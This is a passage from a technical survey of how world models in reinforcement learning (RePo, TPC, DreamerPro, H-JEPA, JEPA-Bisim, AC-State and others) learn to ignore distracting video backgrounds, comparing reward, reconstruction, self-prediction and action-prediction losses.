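Grimm and colleagues cite MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model in board games and Atari, as an example of the value equivalence principle. MuZero learns its model through value gradients specific to one task. The model must keep whatever affects the values used in planning, but it can lose everything else, including passing traffic and objects that matter only in another task. On clean images, this didn't give MuZero an advantage over DreamerV3, whose model is trained mostly by reconstruction. After 200 million frames on 57 Atari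 games, DreamerV3's median score was 830% of a human player's and MuZero's was 693%, though the two agents differ in much more than their losses.

According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), the value equivalence principle can produce models that disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. But a perfect model that includes every passing car is also value equivalent, so something other than the principle has to make the model discard the traffic.

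### RePo: reward pulls information in and a limit keeps it out

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, supplied that pressure by setting a limit on how much the latent state may take from the image. In the notation used for Dreamer, RePo's training objective is

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ln q(r_t \mid z_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t)\,\|\,q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big] < \epsilon.$$

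This is Dreamer's objective without the image term and with a limit $\epsilon$ on the KL term. As in Denoised MDPs, the KL term bounds how much the latent states can reveal about the images. The model stores information only to predict reward, so RePo is a purer version of the content claim than TIA, which also reconstructs the image. Without the reward term, an empty latent state would be optimal.

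Removing the image term also keeps the background from dwarfing the reward in the loss. In RePo the reward competes only with the limit, which the agent enforces through a penalty whose weight it adjusts during training. This weight starts between 0.00001 and 0.0001, so exceeding the limit by 10 nats initially adds at most 0.001 to the loss.

On six Control Suite tasks with grayscale video backgrounds, RePo learned faster and reached higher scores than Dreamer, TIA, Denoised MDP, DBC, DeepMDP and TD-MPC. Zhu and colleagues ran each agent four times. They note that TD-MPC learns its latent state by predicting values, and that nothing in its training ensures that it discards irrelevant information. They did not include plain SAC, which later lost little performance with grayscale video in the audit by Luo and colleagues, so the comparison shows that RePo improves on Dreamer but not that it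 beats every simpler agent.

They also trained a wheeled TurtleBot robot to reach a goal in a furnished room where two televisions along the way played random YouTube videos. After 15,000 steps, RePo succeeded in 62.5% of attempts and Dreamer in none. This test had only two runs per method.

After training RePo, Zhu and colleagues trained a separate decoder on its latent state to see what the state contained. The decoder could redraw the body but very little of the background. As in the centre-of-mass example, the question is whether pose survives along with speed, and here a latent state trained only on reward had kept both. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model having to predict future rewards and its own dynamics. Tomar and colleagues found that longer horizons made results worse, so this may depend on the details of the agent.

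Such a model might still encode anything that reveals the reward. To test this, Zhu and colleagues added a scoreboard to Walker Walk that displayed the total reward so far. RePo scored 873 with the scoreboard and 869 without it, and the decoder recovered the joints but not the score. Displaying the current reward would have been a harder test, because the model would have to compare two readings of a running total to get the same information.

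On plain backgrounds RePo eventually matched Dreamer but learned a little more slowly. This seems to conflict with the DreamerV3 ablation, where the agent relied mostly on reconstruction, but the difference is probably in the tuning. Hafner and colleagues cut the gradients and left the rest of the agent alone, whereas Zhu and colleagues adjusted the limit, the starting penalty and the balance between the two sides of the KL term for each group of tasks. They found that performance depended crucially on these settings. If the limit was too tight, the latent state became degenerate and the reward loss rose. The DreamerV3 ablation measured how much a finished design relies on reconstruction, and RePo is evidence that a different design can do without it, at least on Control Suite tasks with frequent rewards.

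RePo is good evidence that reward can determine what a world model represents when a distractor video is playing. It doesn't show that reward is necessary for this, because every version Zhu and colleagues tested had a reward loss.

### What a target forces the encoder to keep

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is trained to predict the encoding of a future image instead of the image itself. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, studied a JEPA with a second network that predicts some function $p$ of the observation, which can be the reward or anything else, from the latent state. They proved which differences between observations such a model has to keep.

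The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, so that observation $o$ and action $a$ always lead to the same next observation $f(o,a)$. It also assumes perfect training. The encoder $E$, the transition network $T$ and the target network $P$ must satisfy, for every observation and action,

$$T(E(o), a) = E(f(o,a)) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E(o)) = p(o).$$

Two observations are distinguishable if $p$ differs between them, or if some sequence of actions leads from them to two observations where $p$ differs. The theorem states that distinguishable observations always have different latent states.

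If $p(o)$ and $p(o')$ differ, $P$ can't produce both from the same input, so $E(o)$ and $E(o')$ must differ. If the same action leads from two observations to different latent states, $T$ can't have produced both from the same input, so the latent states one step earlier must also differ. This argument also applies to every earlier step. Observations that can't be distinguished this way are bisimilar, with $p$ in place of the reward.

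The theorem guarantees that the encoder won't merge distinguishable observations, but the encoder may still keep indistinguishable ones apart. For a cheetah in front of traffic, a perfectly trained model keeps every difference that ever affects the reward, but it may also keep the cars. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point about DeepMDP, whose losses an encoder could satisfy by copying the whole image. If the target is constant, no two observations are distinguishable and the encoder can collapse completely, as bisimulation metrics do when the reward never varies.

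Yu and colleagues tested this on small images containing zero to eight objects. The two actions add or remove an object, and the reward is 1 when the count equals a fixed number and 0 otherwise. The objects' shape and colour stay the same within an episode, while their positions change at random at every step.

Suppose the rewarded count is four. Images with three and five objects both earn 0, but adding one object raises the first reward to 1 and leaves the second at 0. The same argument separates every pair of counts, so a reward with only two values forces the encoder to keep at least nine different latent states. Yu and colleagues trained the model on data from a random policy and varied the losses. They also trained a separate decoder, which did not affect the encoder, to see what the latent state contained.

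| Losses training the encoder | Structure of the latent states | What the decoder recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Self-prediction and reward | Nine clusters, one per count | No shape, colour or position |
| Self-prediction and a random function of the image | Separate, but not grouped by count | Position, with some colour and shape |
| Reward only | Three rough groups (0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects) | No shape, colour or position |
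| Self-prediction only | A single point | – |

As the last two rows show, the reward loss trained the encoder to separate a few images, and self-prediction spread that separation to all nine counts. Neither loss alone produced the nine clusters.

The first two rows use the same kind of images and the same actions but different targets, so this is a rare experiment in which the target alone changes what a model keeps. It supports the signal claim more than the strict content claim, because the random function determined what the encoder kept even though it was unrelated to any task.

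There are two reasons for caution. During training the encoder sometimes spread its compact clusters into large blobs, and Yu and colleagues show the clusters at their most compact, so the latent states are not always this tidy. And the theorem doesn't explain why colour disappeared. No encoder that keeps random positions can predict its own next latent state perfectly, so the self-prediction loss pushes positions out. Shape and colour are perfectly predictable within an episode, like a photograph behind the cheetah, and neither loss pushes against them. (The random positions also mean that these images do not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumption of a deterministic environment, though the count does.)

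### Why some encoders collapse without reward and others don't

Several experiments have now removed reward from the encoder's training, in whole or in part, with very different results.

| Experiment | Reward gradients still reaching the encoder | Other protection against collapse | Who gathered the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar and colleagues, self-prediction | From the critic | None | The agent | Collapse |
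| Tomar and colleagues, contrastive version | From the critic | Comparison with other examples | The agent | No collapse, low scores |
| Yu and colleagues, self-prediction | None | None | A random policy | Complete collapse |
| Hafner and colleagues, reward and value gradients cut | None | Reconstruction | The agent | Lower scores on some tasks |
| Luo and colleagues, self-prediction | None | Layer normalization in some runs | A SAC agent trained on reward | No collapse, good filtering of noise |

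Much of the difference comes from how each experiment handles the fact that shrinking the latent states easily lowers the self-prediction loss. Suppose the latent states have a length of about 1 and the predictions miss by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04. If the encoder shrinks every latent state tenfold and the transition network shrinks its predictions to match, the squared error falls to 0.0004, although the model predicts no better than before. Training can continue this way until every image has almost the same latent state.

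A stop-gradient on the target makes collapse harder, because the encoder can't lower the loss by moving the next latent state towards the prediction. Tomar and colleagues print a loss without one, and Yu and colleagues deliberately left it out. Both copies of DreamerV3's KL term have a stop-gradient, and Hafner and colleagues added the 1-nat threshold to avoid a model whose dynamics are trivial to predict because it holds too little information. A stop-gradient does not rule out collapse, since an encoder that had already collapsed would still have zero loss.

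Normalization blocks the same shortcut by giving every latent state a similar length. This protection is also partial, because the encoder could still point all the states in the same direction. Reconstruction protects much better, because a decoder can't redraw different images from identical latent states. The DreamerV3 ablation could remove the reward gradients safely because it kept reconstruction, so its result is not evidence about models that have neither.

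How the data was gathered also matters. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, a competent agent gathered the experience, so the second encoder's data showed a body in many poses. In the experiment by Tomar and colleagues, the agent whose encoder was collapsing had to gather its own data. As with Dreamer and DBC, an agent with a poor latent state then collects too little reward to improve it. This loop could make a moderate problem look like total dependence on reward. It can't be the whole explanation, because the model that Yu and colleagues trained on a random policy's data collapsed without such a loop.

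The ablations therefore support the formation claim only for agents that have nothing but reward to prevent collapse. Even there, reward is poor protection in sparse-reward tasks, as DBC showed, and Tomar and colleagues give the same warning about reward prediction. They got robust performance on Cup Catch with sparse rewards by having the model reconstruct only the robot, on a black background, but this requires someone to first specify which pixels belong to the robot.

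### The cost of a new reward

A model that keeps only what one reward requires may be useless for another, depending on what information the new reward needs. Suppose the encoder from the counting experiment has learned its nine clusters, and the designer changes the rewarded count from four to six. The latent state already separates every count, so only a new reward predictor is needed. If the designer instead rewards red objects, the encoder has to be retrained, because the decoder could not recover colour from its latent state. The encoder trained on a random function had kept some colour information.

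The DBC encoder trained on Walker Walk transferred well to standing and running because those rewards depend on the same body. Wang and colleagues changed the reward by adding a brightness bonus and kept the same videos. Neither experiment compared the contents of two latent states trained on the same videos with different rewards, which would be the most direct test of the content claim.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that RePo's dynamics model captures only information relevant to its task, so it is no longer a general model of the environment. This limitation affects the dynamics model as well as the encoder, because the dynamics model has never learned how the missing features change. An agent that has stored its old images can train a new model on them, but they may show few of the situations that a new task involves.

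RePo adapts much better to a change in appearance. Zhu and colleagues trained agents on plain backgrounds and then switched to natural videos. They retrained only the image encoder, without reward, using 10 trajectories recorded with both backgrounds. On three tasks, the agents nearly recovered full performance within 50,000 steps. The dynamics were still correct, so the encoder only had to map the new images to the old latent states.

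Zhu and colleagues suggest training on several rewards at once to make the model more general. But under value equivalence, each additional reward adds value functions that the model has to get right, which can rule out models that ignore part of the scene. Rewards for walking, standing and running add little to what the model must represent, because they all depend on the body. A reward for counting red cars would require it to represent the traffic it could otherwise ignore.

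## Predicting encodings in place of pixels (2021–2026)

RePo copes with video backgrounds because reward alone determines what its model stores, but the model serves only one task. Other researchers have also replaced the reconstruction loss. They think Dreamer fails on moving backgrounds because it has to reconstruct pixels, not because reward has too little influence. Their models predict a short vector that encodes the image instead of the image itself.

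A model that predicts pixels can lower its loss only by drawing the traffic better. If it predicts encodings instead, the encoder can also lower the loss by dropping the traffic, because the model doesn't have to predict what the encoding leaves out. The encoder could drop the cheetah for the same reason, so these methods need a way to make it keep the cheetah.

Deng and colleagues point out that Dreamer doesn't use its decoder when it trains the policy, which needs only predicted latent states and rewards. The decoder is there to shape the latent state, because Dreamer had failed in earlier experiments with only the reward and KL terms. (RePo later succeeded with those two terms, after careful tuning.)

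### Temporal Predictive Coding

Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, replaced Dreamer's decoder with a matching test. Their agent, TPC, takes $K$ recorded sequences and encodes every image. Write $z_t^{(i)}$ for the encoding of the image at step $t$ of sequence $i$, and $h^{(i)}$ for the earlier encodings and actions in that sequence. The dynamics model $F$ gives the probability of an encoding after a given history, and training maximises

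$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{F\big(z_t^{(i)} \mid h^{(i)}\big)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} F\big(z_t^{(i)} \mid h^{(j)}\big)}.$$

The score is high when each encoding is much more likely after its own history than after the other histories. A model that can't distinguish the histories scores 0, and one that always identifies the right history scores $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of sequences in the batch (about 5.5 nats for TPC's batches of 250).

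TPC has three further losses. The first raises the probability that $F$ gives to the true next encoding, because a model can pass the matching test without predicting accurately. The encoder could satisfy this loss by shrinking all encodings to a point, so the second loss matches each image with its own encoding. The third trains the model to predict reward. Training was unstable without the second loss. With the second loss but no matching across time, the agent failed on all three tasks that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Any detail that distinguishes two images helps to match an image with its own encoding, and backgrounds distinguish images very well.

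Nguyen and colleagues prove that an ideal TPC encoder loses nothing the agent could use, provided that the encoding also predicts the reward perfectly. Such an encoder leaves out only information that can't be predicted from the past and doesn't help predict the future. The proof therefore covers noise but not traffic, which is predictable. It also doesn't show that the encoder will drop the noise, which training encourages only if the encoder's capacity is limited.

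The results matched the theory in a test with a randomly chosen background at every step, and only TPC learned the task. Nguyen and colleagues also trained separate decoders on the learned latent states. The decoder for TPC could redraw the body but not the background, while the one for Dreamer could redraw most of the image but not the body.

Natural video is harder to explain because much of it is predictable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it still contains a lot of unpredictable detail, and that much of the rest may be too hard for their network to predict. They acknowledge that a bisimulation metric is better in theory because it can also discard predictable detail. But in their experiments, the bisimulation agent DBC failed on all six tasks with natural video. They note that DBC's original tests used a single video.

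The reward loss is another possible explanation for TPC's success. Nguyen and colleagues gave it a weight of 1 on plain backgrounds and raised that to 100 or 1,000 with video, depending on the task. When every sequence has its own traffic clip, an encoding that recorded only which clip was playing would pick out the right history every time and reach the full 5.5 nats. So the matching test alone doesn't make the encoder keep information about the cheetah, but the reward loss may have done so.

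### DreamerPro and its prototypes

DreamerPro, the agent that Deng and colleagues built, sorts images into clusters and trains the latent state to predict the cluster. Each training step works as follows:

1. The agent makes two copies of a batch of image sequences and shifts each copy by a few pixels at random.
2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder compares every image with 2,500 learned vectors, called prototypes, one for each image in the batch.
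3. An algorithm turns these comparisons into cluster assignments and spreads the images evenly over the prototypes. This prevents collapse, because the images can't all go to one cluster.
4. The latent state has to predict the assignment of its own image, and the encoder has to predict it from the other shifted copy.

Both predictions were necessary for good scores. The KL and reward losses are the same as in Dreamer, except that the reward loss has a weight of 1,000 with video.

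This table gives average scores for TPC, which Deng and colleagues reimplemented, and DreamerPro.

| Task | TPC, plain | TPC, driving videos | DreamerPro, plain | DreamerPro, driving videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 782 | 444 | 897 | 349 |
| Cup Catch | 948 | 477 | 961 | 493 |
| Finger Spin | 524 | 655 | 811 | 826 |
| Reacher Easy | 503 | 462 | 873 | 641 |
| Walker Run | 222 | 161 | 784 | 394 |

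On plain backgrounds, DreamerPro matched or beat Dreamer, while TPC did worse than Dreamer on most tasks. With video backgrounds, DreamerPro still lost about half its score or more on Cheetah Run and Cup Catch. TPC lost a similar share on Cup Catch and 43% on Cheetah Run. Oddly, TPC scored higher on Finger Spin with traffic videos than without them. This may be because the agents had a larger reward weight only in the video experiments, or it may be chance, since the score varied by about 130 between three runs.

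### Less competition for the reward loss

DreamerPro's cluster losses do not distinguish a cheetah from a car, because two images with different traffic can go to different clusters. But these losses are smaller than a pixel loss, so the reward term is larger relative to them. In the earlier invented example, the background added about 119 nats to the pixel loss, and the reward term was 5 nats at a weight of 1,000. If DreamerPro guessed evenly among 2,500 clusters, each of its two cluster losses would be $\ln 2{,}500 \approx 7.8$ nats. The reward term is about 4% of the background's share of the pixel loss but about a third of the two cluster losses combined.

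This makes the two diagnoses hard to separate. Dreamer may fail on video because it redraws pixels, but redrawing pixels does harm partly by drowning out the reward. The ablations by Nguyen and Deng and their colleagues don't settle the question, because they removed the new losses one at a time and always kept the reward loss.

### The moving dot

In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested several world models without using reward. Each training sequence shows a dot on a square for 17 frames, and each action is the distance the dot moves. They trained the models on a million sequences, froze them, and trained a linear layer to predict the dot's position from the predicted latent states. If the layer fails, those states probably don't encode the dot's position.

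The experiments used two kinds of distractors, random noise and small photographs. The distractor either changed at every frame or stayed fixed within a sequence and differed between sequences. The experiments compared a model that reconstructs the image with two joint-embedding models (JEPAs). One JEPA avoided collapse with VICReg, a set of penalties that makes every number in the encoding vary across the batch and keeps the numbers uncorrelated. The other used SimCLR, a contrastive loss.

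When the distractor changed at every frame, all the methods found the dot. The JEPAs needed no extra tuning as the noise got brighter, but the reconstructing model did much worse without retuning. With a fixed distractor, both JEPAs failed, but the reconstructing model still did well up to a noise brightness of 1.5 times the dot's. The JEPAs got worse in a similar way when the distractor was a second dot that didn't move.

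A small invented example shows why. Suppose the encoding is a single number, scaled so that its variance across the batch is 1. This satisfies VICReg's penalties, so only the prediction error is left. The encoding could record any of the following:

| What the encoding records | Best prediction of the next value | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a fixed background | The same value again | 0 |
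| Position of a dot that moves exactly as the action says | Old position plus the action | 0 |
| Position of a dot that also slips at random by about 0.1 | Old position plus the action | 0.01 |
| Noise resampled at every frame | The average, 0 | 1 |

The loss strongly favours the background or the dot over the changing noise. But it never favours the dot over the fixed background, and it favours the background if the dot slips even a little. The background can fill every number in a longer encoding, because a noisy image contains hundreds of independent values and the dot has only two coordinates. Predicting the background is also simpler, since the model can ignore the action and copy its input.

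A reconstruction loss doesn't have this problem because the model has to reconstruct the dot as well as the background. The model leaves out the dot only when it lacks capacity, as seems to happen to Dreamer with traffic. Sobal and colleagues expect the JEPA failure to appear in larger problems too. For example, a JEPA trained on dashcam video might encode the clouds, which are easy to predict, and not the behaviour of other drivers.

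Whether a background changes therefore matters more for these models than how cluttered it is. Sobal and colleagues also trained a model to infer the action. It found the dot in every setting but lost other useful objects when there were three dots.

### The stronger argument in *H-JEPA*

In the moving-dot experiment, the action determines the dot's movement exactly, so an encoder that recorded the dot could also have reached zero loss. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) point out in an appendix to *H-JEPA*, a paper on planning at several timescales, that Sobal and colleagues showed that the bad solution exists, but not that training favors it. The original argument also covered only Gaussian noise and a predictor that copies its input.

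Zhang and colleagues divide what the camera sees into three parts. The background stays constant within an episode but differs between episodes. The foreground is what the agent controls, and it may be partly unpredictable, for example when a gripper touches an object. The rest consists of distractors that move unpredictably and don't respond to the agent. An encoder has "slow-feature collapse" if its latent state depends only on the background and so never changes during an episode. Unlike in ordinary collapse, images from different episodes still get different latent states.

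They first prove that no penalty on the overall spread of the encodings can exclude this. VICReg and SIGReg are both such penalties, and H-JEPA uses SIGReg to push encodings towards a standard bell curve. Suppose a robot has worked in thousands of rooms. An encoder can rank the rooms by brightness and give the room at the 90th percentile the value 1.28, the median room 0 and the room at the 10th percentile −1.28. These values follow the bell curve, so they satisfy the penalty. They also never change within an episode, so the prediction error is zero. The same construction works for any other target shape.

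Zhang and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the prediction loss. Even a predictor that knew the full state of the world and the action couldn't predict random events such as a slip, so an encoder that records such events always has some error. An encoder has zero loss only if its next output depends entirely on its current output and the action. The background meets this condition, as does a robot arm that moves exactly as commanded. A car that drives past predictably would too, and Zhang and colleagues say their argument doesn't distinguish predictable distractors from the background.

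The theorem doesn't determine which zero-loss solution training will find, so this part of the argument rests on experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained 15 models, with SIGReg at five strengths, on DROID, a set of real robot-arm videos in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. In all 15, the predictions became almost insensitive to the action. Replacing a sequence's actions with those from another episode changed the predictions by less than 5%.

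They scored each model's plans by how closely the arm's planned path followed an expert's. A plan that matches the expert's path scores 100%, an arm that doesn't move scores 0%, and a plan worse than not moving scores below zero. The best of the five strengths peaked at about 8% and later fell to −81%. When Zhang and colleagues added a loss that required the model to infer the action, the score rose to 31%. The scores come from 16 recorded video clips, so they compare how well the models plan but don't measure how often a real robot would succeed.

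The usual check for collapse can miss this failure. Zhang and colleagues measured how many independent directions the encodings used, out of 384. The number was between 1 and 14 without SIGReg and high with it. But even with SIGReg, plans made without the action loss were hardly better than not moving.

They also tried a remedy that uses neither reward nor actions, a loss that encourages the encoding to change between frames. This kept the model from ignoring actions, but the plans scored 2%, −15% and −6% at three strengths of the loss. Any movement satisfies such a loss, including that of distractors. The loss can favour the arm over both the background and the distractors only if the arm's movement is more predictable than theirs, and about half of the movement in the encodings was unpredictable.

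SIGReg was enough in simulated tasks with a fixed camera and the same background in every episode. In these tasks, an encoder that recorded only the background would give every frame the same encoding, which SIGReg penalises. As with the plain Control Suite tasks, a good score on them is weak evidence that a model can ignore distractors.

These results support the signal claim. Predictability alone filtered out noise well but filtered out anything that stays still poorly, and the model needed another signal, not necessarily reward, to keep the robot in its representation.

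### New losses inside Dreamer

Several recent methods add encoding prediction to Dreamer and keep its reward loss. *Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) addresses details that are small in the image but important for the task, which a pixel loss tends to neglect in favour of large irrelevant ones. It added a loss for predicting future encodings to DreamerV3 and reported significant improvements on the Distracting Control Suite and on Atari games with a limited number of training steps. The result supports predicting encodings, but it doesn't test whether reward is necessary, because Dreamer's own losses remain.

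*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) removes DreamerV3's reconstruction loss completely. DreamerV3 already predicts part of its latent state through the KL term, but that part consists of random discrete samples. Dreamer-CDP adds a prediction of something steadier. Its encoder turns each image into a vector $u_t$ that depends only on that image, with no randomness and no memory. A second network predicts $u_{t+1}$ from the model's memory of earlier frames and actions, and the loss is the negative cosine similarity between the prediction $\hat u_{t+1}$ and the real vector:

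$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(u_{t+1}),\, \hat u_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ is a stop-gradient. Like normalization, cosine similarity keeps the encoder from shrinking its outputs but not from pointing them all in the same direction. To prevent that, the method relies on theoretical work showing that the predictor must stay near-optimal as the encoder changes. Zhang and colleagues cite the same work and say that their collapsed models had the stop-gradient but not a near-optimal predictor. This loss is not specific to the task, so to ignore a moving background, Dreamer-CDP would depend on its reward loss, its limited capacity or the difficulty of predicting the video.

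Li (2026), in *Contrastive World Models*, published in September 2026, gives a more informative comparison. Li trained three agents with the same recurrent model, planner and reward loss, and changed only the loss that shapes the rest of the representation:

- Dreamer reconstructs the image.
- InfoMax, Li's method, uses a matching test like TPC's. Given the latent state and the actions that follow, the model has to identify the right future image among others in the batch. It does this separately for each patch of the image, so that no single part of the scene is enough.
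- Momentum Prediction predicts the encoding of a future image, with the target coming from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. It has no comparison with other images.

On plain backgrounds, the three agents reached similar scores on Finger Spin, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk. With coloured balls bouncing behind the body, Momentum Prediction barely improved during training on any task, while InfoMax matched or beat Dreamer on two of the three. With natural colour video, InfoMax did much better than the other two on every task.

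All three agents had a reward loss, so a reward loss isn't enough to produce a useful representation when there are distractors. This counts against the simplest version of the content claim, as did Dreamer's failure with a reward weight of 1,000. Li suggests that Momentum Prediction could satisfy its loss by encoding the movement of the distractors, and that the patches prevented this in InfoMax. But Li didn't measure what the latent states contained, and a background video could also help to identify patches. The experiments also used only three runs per task and an older version of Dreamer.

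### A bisimulation loss with no reward

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, went further and removed reward on purpose. Their starting point was DINO-WM, a world model that learns dynamics on the outputs of DINOv2, a large image network that its developers trained without labels. DINO-WM represents each image as 196 patches of 384 numbers and plans by searching for actions that lead to a goal image. Toso and colleagues kept DINOv2 frozen and added a small network that compresses each patch to 32 numbers. They trained this network with a bisimulation loss that has no reward term:

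$$\Big(\lVert w - w' \rVert_2 - \gamma\,\lVert T(w,a) - T(w',a') \rVert_2\Big)^2$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are the latent states of two images, $a$ and $a'$ are the actions that followed, and $T$ is the dynamics model. The loss brings two images together if the model predicts similar next states for them.

Toso and colleagues give two main reasons for dropping reward. They argue that transitions alone already determine which states are equivalent for control. They also want to train on recorded data without rewards and choose the task afterwards, and a reward term would tie the model to one task. When they trained a reward predictor alongside the model on a maze task, its loss fell almost to zero early in training, and they concluded that reward would add little. But the loss could also have fallen because the reward seldom varies, and the test doesn't show what a reward term would have done to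 the latent state.

Dropping the reward term creates a theoretical problem because a bisimulation metric without differences in reward is zero everywhere, as in the worked example of the red and blue walls. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that collapse minimises their loss and prevent it with a penalty like VICReg's. The penalty, not the metric, therefore keeps the states apart.

The design of this penalty affects how strongly the latent states separate by background. Toso and colleagues found that the first principal component of DINOv2's features, the direction in which they vary most, mainly records background and layout. With the ordinary VICReg penalty, the latent states still separated by background. When they required variation only in the other directions, images of the same state on different backgrounds moved closer together. This change relied on their own observation about where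 the features record background, which is a relevance signal from outside.

They tested each model on five altered versions of the scene, four with different colours and one with moving dots. Every model had trained on a single background except one version of DINO-WM, which had varied backgrounds in 40% of its training data. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts. In the maze task, PointMaze, a ball has to reach a target, and in PushT the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Losses are relative to the same model's success on the original background, so a negative loss is an improvement.

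| Task and model | Success, original background | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% | 40.0% |
| PointMaze, DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | 82% | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% | 2.6% |
| PointMaze, JEPA-Bisim without a pretrained encoder | 68% | 29.4% | 61.8% |
| PushT, DINO-WM | 48% | 47.6% | 75.0% |
| PushT, JEPA-Bisim | 36% | 7.8% | 17.0% |

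JEPA-Bisim was much more robust than DINO-WM, even though it did worse on the original PushT background. Both PushT models had only 1,000 training samples. In the fourth row, the same method lost most of its robustness when it had to learn its encoder from scratch, so much of the benefit seems to come from the pretrained features together with the altered penalty. The test is easier than driving videos in one respect, because JEPA-Bisim never had to learn the task with a distractor present.

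Toso and colleagues also derive a limit on how much the planning cost can differ between two similar states. This limit grows in proportion to the planning horizon $T$, whereas with a reward term it would grow as $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, a difference they call the price of learning without reward. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and their horizon of 5 steps, the two factors are 5 and 4.9, but at 1,000 steps they are 1,000 and about 100. If the metric is zero everywhere, though, the limit applies only to an encoder that has nearly collapsed, and it implies little about the trained one.

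### One task or many

The best argument for reward is that images and actions alone may not determine what a robot needs to represent. For example, a cup on a kitchen shelf that stays still during an episode and moves between episodes is background by the definitions in *H-JEPA*. A robot that has to fetch the cup must represent it, while a robot that has to wipe the table can ignore it. The images and actions could be identical in both cases, so a loss that uses only those cannot distinguish the two tasks. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the general point that one environment can have several suitable latent states, depending on whether the aim is prediction, reconstruction, planning or control.

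Researchers who train without reward reply that the model doesn't have to make this choice, because if it represents both the cup and the table, it can serve both robots. Deng and colleagues likewise value a world model as general knowledge that an agent can reuse for later tasks, and they note that learning a representation from reward alone is usually slow because reward is sparse. This is a strong reply to the case for a model trained for one reward, such as RePo. It is weaker when the model lacks the capacity to represent everything and needs some way to choose.

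DINO-WM and H-JEPA specify the task with a goal image instead of a reward. The planner searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to the encoding of that image. The distance between the two includes every difference that the latent state records, whether or not it matters for the goal. In one H-JEPA task, a four-legged robot has to reach a place in a maze, but the goal image also shows its legs in a particular pose, so a difference in pose can add to the distance even when the robot is in the right place.

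Zhang and colleagues partly solved the problem by predicting further ahead. They stacked several models, each with its own latent state and each predicting further ahead than the one below. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which is hard to predict far in advance. A single-level model succeeded in 18% of attempts. A two-level model succeeded in 31% when they planned only at the lowest level but measured the distance to the goal in the upper level's latent state. A three-level model that planned at every level succeeded in 73%.

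The same mechanism removed a distractor without any reward. In a four-room environment, a second dot served as the distractor, moving smoothly but sometimes jumping to a random place. The lowest level encoded both dots, and the higher levels dropped the distractor because a longer prediction was more likely to include a jump. This worked only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In the manipulation tasks, the upper levels discarded little. A long horizon tends to keep whatever changes most slowly, so it can't remove a static background.

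## Using the agent's actions to find what matters (2022–2026)

The action loss that helped the robot-arm models in *H-JEPA* is one alternative to reward for deciding what a model should represent. It trains the model to keep whatever the agent can affect. This signal is always available, because an agent knows its own actions even when reward is rare or missing. Among methods of this kind, AC-State (Lamb et al., 2022) has the strongest theory behind it.

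### How AC-State works

AC-State trains an encoder $f$ with an inverse model, a network that here takes two images, $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$, that are $k$ steps apart, and has to name the first action on the way from one to the other. The loss is

$$-\ln P\big(a_t \mid f(x_t),\, f(x_{t+k});\, k\big),$$

with $k$ drawn at random between 1 and a maximum $K$. Nothing in it refers to reward, and the model doesn't predict images or future latent states.

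An invented example shows why this loss doesn't train the encoder to represent a background video. A robot arm stands at position 1, 2 or 3 in front of a television, and a coin toss moves it left or right at each step. If it goes from 2 to 3 in one step, the action was "right", whatever the television was showing. If it is back at 2 after two steps, the first action was equally likely to be left or right, and the television doesn't help determine which.

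This holds in any exogenous block MDP, the setting in which the task state $s$ and the background $e$ evolve separately. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(a \mid x, x') = \frac{\pi(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(e'\mid e)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,p(s'\mid s,b)\,p(e'\mid e)} = \frac{\pi(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b)\,p(s'\mid s,b)}.$$

The factor for the background appears in every term and cancels. This works only if the policy that gathers the data ignores the background, as a random policy does. If the arm tended to move right when the screen was red, the colour would help predict the action, and the encoder would learn it.

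But an encoder that copied the whole image would predict the action just as well, so AC-State also needs a bottleneck. In theory, the method chooses the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that reach the lowest loss. In practice, Lamb and colleagues penalise the information in the encoding and then round the encoding to the nearest entry in a learned list, so each image gets one of a limited number of discrete states.

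Predicting actions over several steps can make an encoder keep information that one-step prediction lets it drop. Suppose an arm has a block immediately to its right. After one step, the arm's position shows which way it moved, so the encoder can drop the block. After two steps, the arm may be back where it started, having moved either right then left, which pushes the block, or left then right, which doesn't. Only the block's position then reveals the first action, so the encoder has to keep it.

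Lamb and colleagues prove that the best predictor never needs the background, and that no encoder with fewer states than the true number of controllable states can predict as well. The proof assumes a finite number of controllable states, deterministic movement, data covering every state, and a route from every state to every other. These assumptions exclude any robot that can permanently damage itself and most Control Suite tasks, where positions are continuous.

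### From a real robot to nine mazes

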